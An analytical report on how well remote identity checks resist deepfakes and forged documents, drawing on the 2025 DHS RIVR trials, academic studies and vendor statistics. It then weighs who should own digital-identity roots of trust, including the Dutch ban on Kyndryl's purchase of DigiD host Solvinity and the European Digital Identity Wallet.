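The best independent evidence comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of trials that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran at a test facility in Maryland in 2025. Companies submitted their systems, and DHS set minimum thresholds and stricter goals for each, then published the results under code names.

| What DHS tested | Systems | Systems that met every minimum |
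|---|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to an identity document | 16 | 10 |
| Passive liveness check (only analyses the images) | 12 | 1 |
| Active liveness check (also asks the user to do something) | 6 | 1 |
| Telling forged documents from genuine ones | 7 | 1 |

In the matching trial, 1,632 volunteers used three common phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. One of the best systems, from the US company Paravision, made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, or about one in 300,000. But three systems failed to recognise more than half of the genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

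Those comparisons mostly paired people at random, but a real impostor would choose a victim who looks like him, for example by searching a stolen collection of photographs. When DHS compared people from similar demographic groups, the median system made false matches 11 times as often, and only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate acceptably low. These higher rates are the better guide to deliberate fraud.

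The liveness results were much worse. Only one of the 12 passive systems, Paravision's again, stopped enough fakes to meet the minimum. It let through 1.7% of them and refused fewer than 0.5% of real people, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Apparently only one active system, made by Estonia's former card maker Idemia, met every minimum. It let through 3.3% of fakes, refused 4.8% of real people and took 23 seconds, ten times as long as Paravision's. Another active system stopped every fake but refused about 6% of real people, one percentage point over the limit.

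According to Paravision, DHS found higher error rates among older users in some active systems, a serious drawback for a pension office. Biometric Update reported that an earlier DHS trial found a similar spread, with a median error rate of 2% on screens and printouts and a worst result of 88%.

If Paravision's 1.7% rate held in a mass attack, 17,000 impostors would get through in a million attempts. It might not hold, because the attackers wouldn't use the same mix of fakes as DHS. Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* describes the trial as aimed at people using high-resolution photographs, displays, face masks "and other techniques". These are mostly presentation attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the checks would detect injected AI-made video.

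The document trial had the worst results. DHS used driving licences from Maryland and California and forgeries from a lab that works with DHS investigators. The system that refused the fewest genuine cards, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the forgeries. Another refused more than 97% of genuine cards but accepted over 10% of forgeries, so it accepted forgeries at a higher rate than genuine cards. Only one system met the minimum standards for both error rates, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

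DHS is now extending the trials to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Applications, which opened in stages from September 2026 according to Newsroom America, cover document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data. The document tests use genuine and counterfeit cards and smartphone images, and DHS measures the error rates independently of the companies (Singal, 2026, *Inside DHS's RIVR*). The new tests should fill the largest gap in the 2025 results.

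The code names make the trials less useful to buyers. Four of the five companies that met every goal for matching have identified themselves, but the company whose system refused 97% of genuine cards doesn't have to, so a government could be using that system without knowing how it performed.

### Tests with AI-made faces

Academic tests have covered AI-made faces, but on a much smaller scale. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) built an identity check that combines software for spotting fakes with randomly chosen gestures, then attacked it themselves. Six volunteers each did six sessions as themselves and 12 with software replacing their face with someone else's in real time. All 72 attack sessions used injection.

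The check let through two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and refused four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). These samples are too small to estimate either rate precisely. The attack results are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 10%, or about 3,000 to 100,000 successful impersonations per million attempts. The real uncertainty is wider because only six people took part.

Firc and colleagues discarded sessions in which the user ran out of time and kept no count of them. The check is supposed to refuse anyone who doesn't finish in time, so it probably stops a larger share of attacks, and refuses a larger share of honest people, than the published figures show.

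Comparing the detector's performance when volunteers sat still and when they moved is more informative. The measure is AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.878 while the volunteers sat still and 0.988 during the gestures that followed, although it had not been trained on either of the face-replacing programs.

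Against one of the two programs, one kind of gesture was less effective than sitting still, scoring 0.840 compared with 0.910. Firc and colleagues conclude that operators should keep re-testing their gestures as attacks change. Attackers also took about a second longer to complete each gesture, which gives the operator another clue, though faster computers may remove this delay.

Detectors do far worse when they have only a picture to examine. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested published detectors on more than 500,000 high-quality fake images. Fewer than half of the detectors scored an AUC above 0.6, and the worst scored 0.5. Routine image compression also made performance much worse. The study's code is in a repository belonging to Sumsub, which sells identity checks and may benefit if free detectors look bad. The repository is public, so others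 can repeat the test.

Identity checks can also use evidence from outside the picture, such as how a phone moves while its owner takes a selfie. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could spot simulated attacks from this movement alone, using 375 recordings from 30 people. One method accepted 43.8% of the simulated attacks and refused no genuine users. Another accepted 32% but refused about 2.4% of genuine users.

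Those results would be very poor for a check used on its own, but the movement check is meant only to support the face check. If the two failed independently, adding the movement check would cut successful impostors by about two-thirds without asking the user to do anything. However, the simulated attacks were few and simple, and Rantahalvari and colleagues did not test real injection attacks. Some of them work for Candour, a Finnish identity-checking company.

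### What the standards require

NIST's guidelines set numerical limits for US government services that check people remotely.

| Mistake | NIST's limit |
|---|---|
| Accepting a stranger's face as a match | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failing to recognise the right person | 1 in 100 |
| Accepting an impostor who presents a fake to the camera | Under 7% |
| Accepting a forged document | 10% |
| Refusing a genuine document | 10% |

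These limits are loose for defending against a mass attack. If a check only just met them, and the face and document parts failed independently, 0.07 × 0.1 = 0.7% of attacks would pass both, or about 7,000 in a million. The check could also refuse more than a million of ten million honest applicants, nearly all because of the document limit. However, stricter limits might have left agencies with no system to buy, since six of the seven document systems in the DHS trial failed to meet DHS's own minimums.

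NIST has separate rules for injection attacks, but they don't include a maximum pass rate. Operators must use technical controls that make it more likely that the images come from a genuine sensor. They must also examine all submitted images for signs of forgery, test their software against known fakes, and record how many it misses. Services that rely on the check can ask for those figures. According to the guidelines, even these measures can't stop every injection attack. The guidelines allow remote checks at the two lower levels of assurance, but at the highest level a trained official has to meet the applicant in person.

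According to Rantahalvari and colleagues, the European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 defines the methods and instruments of injection attacks and a framework for evaluating defences, including tests with genuine users. It complements an older international standard that covers only presentation attacks. Another European document, ETSI TS 119 461, sets rules for how trust service providers, the kind of company a man in Murcia allegedly tried to deceive, check applicants. It requires independent testing of injection detection according to CEN/TS 18099.

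India's UIDAI has asked developers to build a near-real-time detector, which would have to keep up with nearly five million Aadhaar face checks a day, the average between January and August 2025. If it wrongly refused 1% of them, it would turn away nearly 50,000 people a day. The detector therefore needs to refuse very few genuine users while letting few fakes through, and the trials suggest that few existing products do both.

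### What the sellers count

Companies that sell identity checks publish far more alarming figures, which seem to contradict one another. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) attributes one in five biometric fraud attempts to deepfakes. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *One in every 100 identity check failures involves a deepfake document* (2026) reports the much smaller share in its title. Persona (2026) found AI-generated content in nearly a quarter of 27 million fraudulent selfies. ASIS International (2026) cites a breakdown from another seller, Shufti.

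| Company | Its figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Entrust | One in five involves a deepfake | Biometric fraud attempts, September 2024 to September 2025 |
| Persona | 23.5% include AI-made content | Selfies that failed for fraud-related reasons, early 2026 |
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions | One in 100 contains a deepfake | All failed identity checks, 2026 |
| Shufti | 42.3% use the face of someone who doesn't exist | Deepfake fraud, 2025 |

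The first and third figures can both be right. Suppose 10,000 checks fail, 9,500 because of problems such as a blurred photograph or an expired card, and 500 because they are biometric fraud attempts. If 100 of those 500 involve a deepfake, deepfakes account for one in five biometric fraud attempts and one in 100 failed checks.

Some of the figures are also poorly documented. LexisNexis Risk Solutions gives no method, and it is unclear whether its one in 100 figure is a measurement or part of a forecast by the research firm Juniper. The company reports a 180% annual increase in attacks, which would nearly triple them, but quotes its head of fraud and identity as saying that attacks are "practically doubling". Persona is much more open about the limits of its figures, explaining that it counts every attempt, so a fraudster who tries 200 times appears 200 times, and that its customers choose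 how strict their checks are.

Persona also treats every selfie flagged by its software as fraudulent. Some of these must belong to honest people, since every liveness system in the DHS trial whose figures are public refused at least a few honest users. Counting this way, a company that checked a billion honest selfies and wrongly flagged 1% would report ten million frauds when there were none.

None of these figures can show how often deepfakes succeed, because a deepfake that passes looks like an ordinary customer. A company that catches 100 out of 100 deepfakes and one that catches 100 out of 1,000 both report 100. When a company improves its detector, its count goes up even if the number of attacks hasn't changed. Measuring successes requires attacking the check with known fakes, as DHS did, or tracing confirmed frauds back to the check they passed.

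The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) predicts that scalable injection attacks will increase and recommends that companies regularly stress-test their identity checks. Published results from those tests would be more useful than all four figures in the table.

The sellers' data are still useful for showing what attackers commonly try. About 86% of the selfies in Persona's sample were presentation attacks, and more than three-quarters of the whole sample involved no AI. Even people who injected a video were nearly three times as likely to use footage of a real person as an AI-made face. Software that looks only for signs of AI would miss the attacks that don't use it. The sample probably underrepresents good deepfakes, though, because they are the most likely to have passed the checks.

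### Four designs compared

An impostor who works remotely faces a different problem in each of the designs below.

| Design | What a faked face can win | Who gets refused by mistake | Resistance to mass remote attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip card with PIN, issued in person | Nothing at login | People who have lost the card or forgotten the PIN | High |
| Central biometric match | A login at any service that accepts a face check on the user's own phone | People with worn fingerprints, poor cameras or changed faces | Low on the user's phone, higher on a scanner at a counter |
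| Phone app enrolled by selfie | A lasting credential in the victim's name | People whose phone or document the software can't read | Low at enrolment, high afterwards |
| Certificate issued by video call | A certificate that can sign contracts | Few people, but everyone has to wait for a member of staff | Medium |

The chip card is strongest because the attacker has to steal a card and PIN from each victim, and AI doesn't make cards any easier to steal. The exception is a flaw in the keys themselves, like the one in 2017.

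If an attacker finds a fake that passes a central biometric match, the same method may work at every service for anyone whose photograph the attacker has. Unlike twenty separate banks, the central authority sees every attempt, so it can notice the same background or phone behind hundreds of different names if somebody is looking for such patterns. One repair also protects everybody. Scanners at counters resist mass attacks better, since an impostor can visit only so many counters in a day.

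An app enrolled by selfie checks the user's face only once. After that, the phone holds a key, and an attacker needs the phone to impersonate the user. But an impostor who passes the face check has a credential that works until somebody notices. The trials suggest that enrolment is the worst point at which to rely on a selfie and a picture of a card, because both checks are weak and the reward is large. Estonia's Smart-ID avoids this problem for people who open their account with an ID card.

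Video calls hold up better against mass attacks than their reputation suggests, because each call needs a staff member. A million ten-minute calls would take about 167,000 hours, and a certificate company would notice the attack long before the calls were finished. The attack could still do damage, because the queue would lock out honest applicants. The need for staff does not protect a single well-chosen victim. NIST requires the staff who take such calls to learn the signs of manipulated video and to ask for unexpected movements at random, and Firc and colleagues' results suggest that these movements help.

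### Signed credentials

AI can make a convincing picture of a driving licence, but it can't produce a valid digital signature without the private key. Governments are therefore moving from pictures of documents to signed credentials, such as mobile driving licences, which are held on a phone and carry the issuing authority's signature. *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US government's shared sign-in service has added these licences. *AI fraud accelerates US' shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) reports that NIST, Congress and the Treasury are moving the same way because AI fraud and mass data breaches have exposed the limits of checking documents.

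The change is smaller in Estonia, where Smart-ID+ only replaces one key-based login with a more secure one. In the United States, a signed licence can replace a photograph of a plastic card, the kind of evidence that did so badly in the DHS trial.

Checking the issuer's digital signature makes the document part of an identity check much more reliable. The software runs a calculation that gives a definite answer instead of judging whether a hologram looks right, so a sound system would accept practically no forgeries and refuse few genuine credentials. NIST exempts this kind of check from its 10% error limits and reserves its highest grade of evidence, "superior", for documents that carry the issuer's signature. Many passports already have a chip with a signed photograph, which a phone can read.

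A signature proves that the issuer vouched for the data, but not that the right person is holding the phone. Someone with Leena's stolen passport could read the genuine signed photograph from its chip, and would then need only a faked face to match it. A mobile licence has a similar weak point when the issuer loads it onto a phone. If the issuer checks Leena in person, an impostor has to go to an office. If it accepts a selfie, the risk moves from the bank's selfie check to the issuer's, and an impostor who passes that check once can use the licence with every service that accepts it.

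Signed credentials make the issuer's key more valuable to a thief, and they make users depend on the security of their phone and its maker. They don't help when a caller persuades a user to approve a request.

The greatest practical risk may be that impostors will use photographs of documents, which services have to keep accepting because some people will have no signed credential for years. Suppose 80% of a country's people have a signed credential, but a million attacks use photographs and 0.1% succeed, the same rate as before. Then 1,000 impostors still get in, as many as if nobody had a signed credential.

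A service can prevent most of this by refusing the photograph route for anyone who already has a signed credential. If the attackers choose victims at random, 800,000 of the million attempts fail immediately, and about 200 of the remaining 200,000 succeed. If attackers can find out who lacks a credential, they will concentrate on those people, who are likely to be older or poorer than average.

NIST recommends trained staff, whom it calls trusted referees, for applicants who can't pass the usual checks. Referees can see applicants in person or by video. They cost more per applicant than software, but far fewer applicants would need them if most of the population could use a signed credential instead.

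## Who should own the root of trust

Signed credentials stop an impostor from faking a document, but every service still relies on the issuer's signing key and the register behind it. Owning these roots of trust involves at least five powers, and a different body can hold each one, although people often discuss ownership as a choice between the state and private companies.

### Five powers

| Power | What its holder could do wrong | Who holds it in Estonia |
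|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Exclude people, or approve something unsafe | Parliament and the EU |
| Keeping the register | Enter a false person or delete a real one | The state |
| Holding the signing keys | Issue a certificate in anyone's name | Zetes for new ID cards, SK ID Solutions for everything else |
| Running the machines | Cause an outage, or copy data and keys | Thales for making cards, the two certificate companies for their own services |
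| Auditing | Miss a fault or keep quiet about it | Accredited auditors, the state authority RIA and, in practice, university researchers |

This division limits the damage any one body can do. For example, checking the register would expose a certificate company that invented a citizen, but not one that gave a stranger a certificate in Leena's name.

The technical setup also has to keep these powers separate. Whoever runs a server can usually read what is on it, so a state that stores its signing key in a file on a contractor's server has in effect given the contractor the key. The state can avoid this by keeping the key in hardware that signs without releasing it, like the chip on an identity card.

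Auditors can do their job only if they can get evidence and publish it. Estonia's open directory of public keys let outside researchers do both, while the Aadhaar authority withheld its security files from India's state auditor. That authority also keeps the register, runs the central matching and writes many of the rules, so it often responds to reports of faults it is responsible for.

### An American buyer for DigiD's host

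DigiD is the login that Dutch residents use for tax, health, pension and municipal services. The state owns it, and the government agency Logius controls the application, its architecture and its security requirements. Since 2020, Solvinity, a private company in Amsterdam, has run the platform that DigiD runs on, as well as the platforms for the government's citizen portal and business gateway. Computer Weekly's *US bid for Dutch ID infrastructure raises sovereignty concerns* reports that DigiD has 16.5 million users and handled 645 million logins in 2025.

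In November 2025 Kyndryl, an American IT company spun off from IBM, announced that it would buy Solvinity. A British private equity firm already owned 60% of Solvinity. The news embarrassed Amsterdam's city council, which had just picked Solvinity in its first tender to include digital autonomy as a criterion. Deputy mayor Alexander Scholtes explained that European procurement rules don't let a city choose suppliers by who owns them.

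Two Dutch authorities examined the purchase. The competition authority, ACM, cleared it in February 2026 and shared its findings with the Bureau Toetsing Investeringen (BTI), the government bureau that screens investments for security risks. The law firm Houthoff reports in *Kyndryl/Solvinity* (2026) that the companies had not at first intended to notify the BTI. They argued that Kyndryl already had influence in the sector because it leads a consortium building two data centres for the Ministry of Defence. The BTI and later a judge rejected this argument because the ministry will own the data centres and Kyndryl is only a contractor.

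### How American law could reach a Dutch login

The state's lawyers concluded that Solvinity would fall within reach of certain American laws that apply abroad, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament of 10 February. Most of the debate concerned the CLOUD Act of 2018. Biometric Update's *Europe’s digital sovereignty push meets US security law in Dutch Kyndryl decision* explains that the act lets American authorities, with a valid legal order, require a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data it possesses or controls, even if it stores the data abroad. Applied to Solvinity, the argument has four steps:

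1. Kyndryl is an American company, so American courts can give it orders.
2. As Solvinity's owner, Kyndryl could tell Solvinity what to do.
3. Kyndryl would therefore control any data that Solvinity can read, even on servers in Amsterdam.
4. An American order to Kyndryl could then reach data about Dutch residents.

Kyndryl disputed the third step. Its senior vice-president Piet Bil told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the EU would be able to read the data or switch off the services. The company also promised to tell customers about every government request, appoint a European guardian to decide on access to data, and ask a Dutch court for a ruling if its headquarters tried to force access. Sarah El Boujdaini, a member of parliament, pointed out that an American order could forbid the company to tell its customers. Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026) reports that in the end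 Kyndryl could guarantee only that it would do its best.

Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University, was more worried about sanctions. A CLOUD Act request goes through a court, but an American president can sanction people, organisations or countries without going to court, Computer Weekly reported from the same hearings. Evelyn Austin of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom cited nine employees of the International Criminal Court who can no longer receive American services. A promise to keep the data in the Netherlands addresses the concern that the CLOUD Act could expose it, but not the concern that sanctions could lock people out.

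According to Biometric Update, there is no public evidence that American authorities had sought DigiD data or that either company had mishandled any. The worry was about a future conflict between the two governments. It seems reasonable to base a decision about DigiD on that worry, because moving it to another host would take the state many months and would have to start before a conflict broke out.

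### The ban of 25 May 2026

Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary responsible, banned the purchase on 25 May 2026 on the BTI's advice. In her letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026), she wrote that she had received serious signs that the companies were about to complete the deal. She based the ban on the Telecommunications Act, which lets the government forbid a takeover that threatens the public interest. It is the only ban since the BTI began work in 2020, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Dutch Government Blocks U.S. Acquisition of Cloud Provider*.

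Kyndryl replied that it was "extremely disappointed" and that politics had overshadowed the benefits of the deal for Dutch citizens (Kyndryl's *Media statement* (2026)). There had been political pressure, but that doesn't show that the security advice was wrong. A campaign group collected more than 200,000 signatures against the sale (NL Times' *Strong reactions after Netherlands blocks US takeover of Solvinity, DigiD operator* (2026)). Parliament had also passed a motion asking the government not to renew the hosting contract in 2028 if Solvinity was American-owned by then (Techzine's *Kyndryl acquisition likely to cost Solvinity key Dutch contract*).

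Outsiders can't settle the question because the government has kept the advice secret. In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, Aerdts (2026) refused a member of parliament's request for the full risk analysis, citing business secrets and national security, and offered a confidential briefing instead.

Solvinity and its majority shareholder, Host Lux, objected to the ban and asked the Rotterdam District Court to suspend it until their objection was decided. On 14 July the court refused, because waiting would do them no irreversible harm. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the judge also found that the state secretary had the power to impose a ban and could reasonably see the purchase as a threat. But he told her to examine whether a less drastic measure would be enough, and ordered her to pay the other parties' legal costs because she had withheld too many documents. News reports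 that the court "confirmed" the ban overstate the ruling, which left most of the companies' arguments undecided.

The judge suggested an alternative: encrypting all the data and giving the key to the government or a third party, so that Kyndryl would have nothing readable to hand over. This would protect stored data well against the CLOUD Act, although a server usually has to work with some readable data while logging people in. It would not protect against sanctions, because a company that can't read the data can still switch off the machines. Forcing a sale of the government services to a European company would have dealt with both problems (flib.nl's *Government ban on Kyndryl’s takeover of Solvinity*), but it would also have removed what was probably a large part of Kyndryl's reason for buying Solvinity.

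Aerdts upheld the ban on 13 October after additional research, according to Telecompaper's *Dutch govt upholds veto on Solvinity sale to Kyndryl after owner's appeal*. Techzine's *Kyndryl abandons Solvinity acquisition, but case not yet closed* reports that Kyndryl has given up on the deal. But Solvinity's owner had appealed to the courts by 3 December, and it could claim damages from the state if it wins.

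### What the ban changed

The ban stops an American court or president from using legal power over an American parent company to reach the machines that run DigiD. But DigiD still depends on one private company, Solvinity, whose British majority owner wants to sell. Selling to another European company would not give DigiD a second platform, and an outage at Solvinity would still stop logins.

The state is also tied to Solvinity under a contract that ends in August 2028 at the latest. Logius extended it on 6 May, before the ban, because it couldn't have finished a tender and a handover by August 2026. Aerdts expects a handover to take six to twelve months, so Logius has to choose the next host by August 2027 if that takes twelve, or by February 2028 if it takes six. As of December 2026, that leaves only eight to fourteen months.

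Aerdts told parliament that several suppliers could do the work, so the state relies on Solvinity but isn't locked in. The new tender will fall under defence procurement law, which gives the state more room to limit security risks. This may help with the problem Amsterdam had when it wanted an autonomous supplier but could not ask about suppliers' ownership.

The cabinet told parliament that it had not considered buying Solvinity, and that company ownership is in principle a matter for the market (Tweede Kamer (2026)). In July, Hart van Nederland's *Rechtbank laat verbod op overname DigiD-beheerder in stand* (2026) linked to a report that the government had been offered the company and declined. Logius's director, Bert Voorbraak, has said that the goal is a government cloud that doesn't depend on commercial parties. In the meantime, Logius is considering encrypting its databases, limiting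 platform access to a few employees and taking over some of Solvinity's tasks.

### The state, because identity is a right

Valtna-Dvořák's interview study of 41 Estonian experts argues that electronic identity is a right. The case for state ownership that follows from this has three premises:

1. People need an electronic identity to use their other rights once public services no longer offer an acceptable alternative, as in Estonia.
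2. Everyone should have what they need to use their rights, including people whom no company could serve at a profit.
3. Only the state has a duty to serve everyone.

The first two arguments are persuasive for a country like Estonia, but less so for one where people can still do everything at a counter. The third isn't enough to justify state ownership, because a state can guarantee a right without providing the service itself, as when it pays private lawyers to defend people who can't afford one. It supports a state that sets the rules, keeps the register and makes sure everyone can get a credential, but it doesn't show that civil servants should run the servers.

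Critics reply that state-run systems break down, exclude people and enable surveillance. South Korea's burnt data centre had standby servers for very few of its systems, and Aadhaar's fingerprint checks often reject legitimate users. A state that owns every part of the identity system could also record each login and use the record against its opponents. *The Decentralisation Paradox in Digital Identity*, by Konstantinidis, Mavridis and Markakis (2026), warns that an authority able to cancel someone's credentials could effectively cut that person off from society.

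Defenders of state ownership can answer that the public has ways to correct a state. India's Supreme Court ruled that nobody should lose a benefit because authentication failed, South Korea's audit board published the causes of the fire, and the Rotterdam court penalized a state secretary for her secrecy. These remedies need independent courts and auditors. A state root is dangerous in a country without them, but private ownership would offer little protection there, because a government that controls its courts can also give orders to banks.

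### Banks, because they already check their customers

In Sweden, a private identity system is widely used for dealing with public offices as well as for banking. BankID started in 2003 and belongs to a company owned by several banks, which issue it to their customers. More than eight million people use it, in a country of under eleven million.

The argument for letting banks own the root of trust is mostly about incentives. Banks often lose money when an impostor empties an account, so they have a reason to keep impostors out. The law also already requires them to find out who their customers are. Those customers log in often and notice quickly when something breaks, whereas a tax office might hear from most people once a year. Estonia took a similar route when banks and telecoms firms founded its first certificate company.

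However, a bank chooses its customers, and the people it turns away are often those who most need public services. In Sweden, people can't get a BankID unless they have a Swedish personal identity number and a bank that will accept them. A state can reduce this problem by requiring banks to accept people, and EU law already gives legal residents a right to a basic payment account. The state can also issue its own credential to anyone the banks leave out. With either remedy, the state guarantees the service, as the argument from rights requires.

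Private ownership leaves part of the root of trust with the state, because BankID ties each user to a number from the state's register. The banks hold the signing keys and run the systems, but if the register has the wrong entry for a person, their bank will repeat the mistake.

The state may also have to step in when a private company fails. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and it went bankrupt. The government had relied on those certificates and had to replace them. Because DigiNotar was bankrupt, the cost fell on the state and on everyone else who had trusted the company.

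### Several accredited issuers

The obvious remedy for a single point of failure is to have several owners. For example, a public body could accredit five certificate companies and let residents choose among them. An outage at one would affect only its own customers, who could switch, and the companies would have to compete on service. The state would keep control of the rules and the register.

Forgery gets easier, though, because services accept certificates from all five. Suppose each company has a 1% chance per year of a break-in that lets a thief issue certificates in any name. The chance that at least one has such a break-in is

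1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%,

which is nearly five times the risk with a single company.

The state can limit this by having each resident register a choice of issuer and requiring services to reject certificates for that person from any other issuer. A thief who broke into one company could then impersonate only its customers. With five companies of equal size, that would be a fifth of the population, so the expected number of people exposed would be about the same as with one company, but each outage would affect far fewer people. However, every service would have to consult the register, so everyone would depend on it too. Services could keep recent copies of the register so that they could keep working if it went down.

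Termont and Esteves (2026) raise a different objection in *OpenID for European Digital Identity*. They criticise the official lists of trusted issuers on which EU schemes rely, because getting on a list depends on economic and political incentives. They expect this to concentrate digital identity in a few hands again, with vendor lock-in and government abuse among the risks. Sharing the root does move the final authority to whoever keeps the list. But a list of issuers is much easier to guard than an identity service, because it is short, it rarely changes, and anyone can read it. A government that removed a company for political reasons would have to do so in public.

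The concern that a few issuers would hold most of the control is harder to dismiss. Once an issuer has millions of customers, removing it from the list of accredited issuers locks them all out, so the supervisor has a strong reason not to. Accreditation rules would need to keep an issuer's existing certificates working for a few months after its removal, unless its signing key has been stolen.

### People, with credentials on their own phones

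Supporters of self-sovereign identity don't want people to depend on any of these bodies when they prove their identity. They argue that whoever stands between a person and a service can watch and block every visit. A signed credential on Leena's phone removes the go-between, because a shop can check the signature without contacting the issuer. She also decides what to show, and can prove that she is over 18 without giving her name. They conclude that she should hold the credentials herself.

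The conclusion follows for the moment when Leena uses her credential, but she still has to get it from somebody. Konstantinidis and colleagues use the term "decentralisation paradox" for the way such schemes redistribute central control without removing it. Their paper is a conceptual analysis without measurements, but its examples support the point. Bhutan's national scheme has moved between three blockchains, the shared databases that were supposed to replace a central authority. It still relies on official registries of trusted issuers, and a national law determines which issuers count. In Buenos Aires, people can issue credentials to themselves, but few others recognise those credentials.

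A bank that asks Leena to prove her age wants confirmation from someone else. Each service could decide for itself which issuers to trust, an arrangement known as a web of trust, but Konstantinidis and colleagues judge this impractical for a large population.

Self-held credentials also give people more to look after. If Leena loses her phone, she loses all her credentials, and a thief who can unlock it gets them all. Konstantinidis and colleagues warn that the law may then treat her as having failed in her duty to keep them safe. People without smartphones can't take part.

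Supporters of moving control can fairly reply that a state learns much less by issuing a credential once than by handling every login, provided that validity checks don't report each use to the issuer. A paper card with a chip could serve people without phones. These points support a better way to carry credentials, but they don't settle who should sign them.

### Which failures each arrangement invites

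| Who holds the root | How an impostor gets in | Who gets locked out | Who learns most about people | Who can order a repair | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state alone | Through one wrong register entry or one careless office | Everyone, if the central service stops | The state, if logins pass through it | Ministers and courts | Taxpayers |
| Banks | Through a bank's enrolment check | People without accounts, and nearly everyone in a shared outage | The banks | The banks' owners, and regulators more slowly | Services and customers, or the state after a bankruptcy |
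| Several accredited issuers | Through the weakest issuer | One issuer's customers at a time | Each issuer learns about its own customers | The supervisor who keeps the list | Each issuer, and customers who have to switch |
| People, in a wallet | By getting a credential onto his own phone | People with lost, old or no phones | Nobody in particular, if the design is good | Issuer, wallet maker and phone maker, each for its own part | Often the user first |

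The two right-hand columns deserve more weight than they usually get. In 2017 Estonia switched off its weak cards within about a day of the cabinet's decision. A group of banks might have taken longer to agree to a shutdown that would lose all of them business. With wallets, the issuer could cancel the credentials, but it may have no authority over whoever would have to fix a fault in the app or the phone.

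On this evidence, the state should keep the rules, the register and the power to suspend credentials, because only the state can be required to serve everyone and to act immediately. It has less reason to hold the signing keys or run the machines itself. Competing companies can do both, provided the state can replace them and block the sale of any of them. Nobody who holds any of these powers should also be the only auditor.

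### The European wallet as a test

A 2024 regulation created the European Digital Identity Wallet, which combines all four positions. The wallet is a phone app that holds people's official identity data and other signed credentials, such as a driving licence, for use across the EU. A state can issue a wallet itself, commission someone else to do it, or recognise one from an independent provider. Several issuers can put credentials in a wallet, and the user decides which to show.

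The regulation has been in force since May 2024, but member states had until late December 2026 to offer at least one wallet, so the duty was not yet due in early December. In the autumn, Biometric Update described the states as still preparing to introduce theirs. Banks and other companies that must use strong authentication for customer logins have about a year longer to start accepting the wallets. The wallets are free for residents and optional.

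The rules on repair are better than most. If a security breach makes a wallet unreliable, the state that provides it must suspend it and, if nobody fixes the fault within three months, withdraw it. Estonia's 2017 remote repair would have met that deadline, but replacing the cards would not have.

Konstantinidis and colleagues point out that each member state keeps lists of trusted bodies, so the wallet's root of trust is the same kind of official list that an Estonian login relies on. Termont and Esteves argue that the wallet offers no clear gain in control, privacy or portability over existing logins, and that privacy problems may only move from the login provider to the wallet provider. They acknowledge that the wallet works offline, which matters more than they suggest, since mobile identity cards stayed useful at South Korean banks after the fire.

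A wallet issued after a face check on the user's own phone would have the same weakness as any app enrolled by selfie. States can avoid this by asking people to tap an identity card and enter its PIN.

### The phone maker as a hidden root

Before an issuer puts a credential on Leena's phone, it needs some assurance that a thief couldn't copy the credential off it. On a typical phone, it could get that assurance as follows:

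1. The wallet app asks the phone's security hardware to create a key pair.
2. The phone produces a signed statement that the private key is inside that hardware and can't leave it. The chain of signatures ends with a key that belongs to Apple or Google.
3. Apple's or Google's own service may also confirm that the app is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the phone.
4. The issuer checks all this and signs a credential tied to the new key.

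The issuer has never seen the phone, so it relies on Apple or Google to confirm that the phone is secure. If that check is compulsory, the company behind it is a root of trust, even though no government lists it as one. An impostor who could forge the company's confirmations could make a computer look like a safe phone. A mistake in the check could shut out all phones of one type in every country that uses it, and a phone with an independent version of Android might fail even when it is secure.

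The regulation doesn't name Apple or Google, and wallet providers largely decide how much to depend on those companies' checks. The provider can also keep the key on a secure server, or the user can keep it on a chip card that the phone reads. Either choice changes who has to be trusted, since a server's operator can lock everyone out and a card again requires trust in its maker. In both cases, the app still runs on Apple's or Google's operating system, and most people will install it from one of their app stores. Konstantinidis and colleagues find the same dependence in the mobile driving licences of several American states, which Apple Wallet and Google Wallet can hold, and in the phone version of Japan's identity card.

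This weakens what the Dutch government achieved with its ban. It spent half a year keeping the machines that run DigiD out of American ownership, partly for fear of American sanctions. If the Dutch wallet came to need a live check by Apple or Google, American sanctions could reach its users through that check, whoever owned the servers, and the government could not prevent this by blocking a sale. The danger would probably be greatest for particular people, such as the staff of the International Criminal Court, rather than for the whole population.

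A Dutch minister can instruct Logius and enforce a contract with a hosting company, but could not order a phone maker to repair a flawed security chip. If researchers found a flaw in the chip of a popular phone, the state could only wait for the maker to fix it or stop accepting that model. If it stopped accepting the model, owners would have to pay for new phones. A chip card that works without a phone would let them keep using public services in the meantime, which is a good reason for states to keep issuing cards after they introduce digital wallets.
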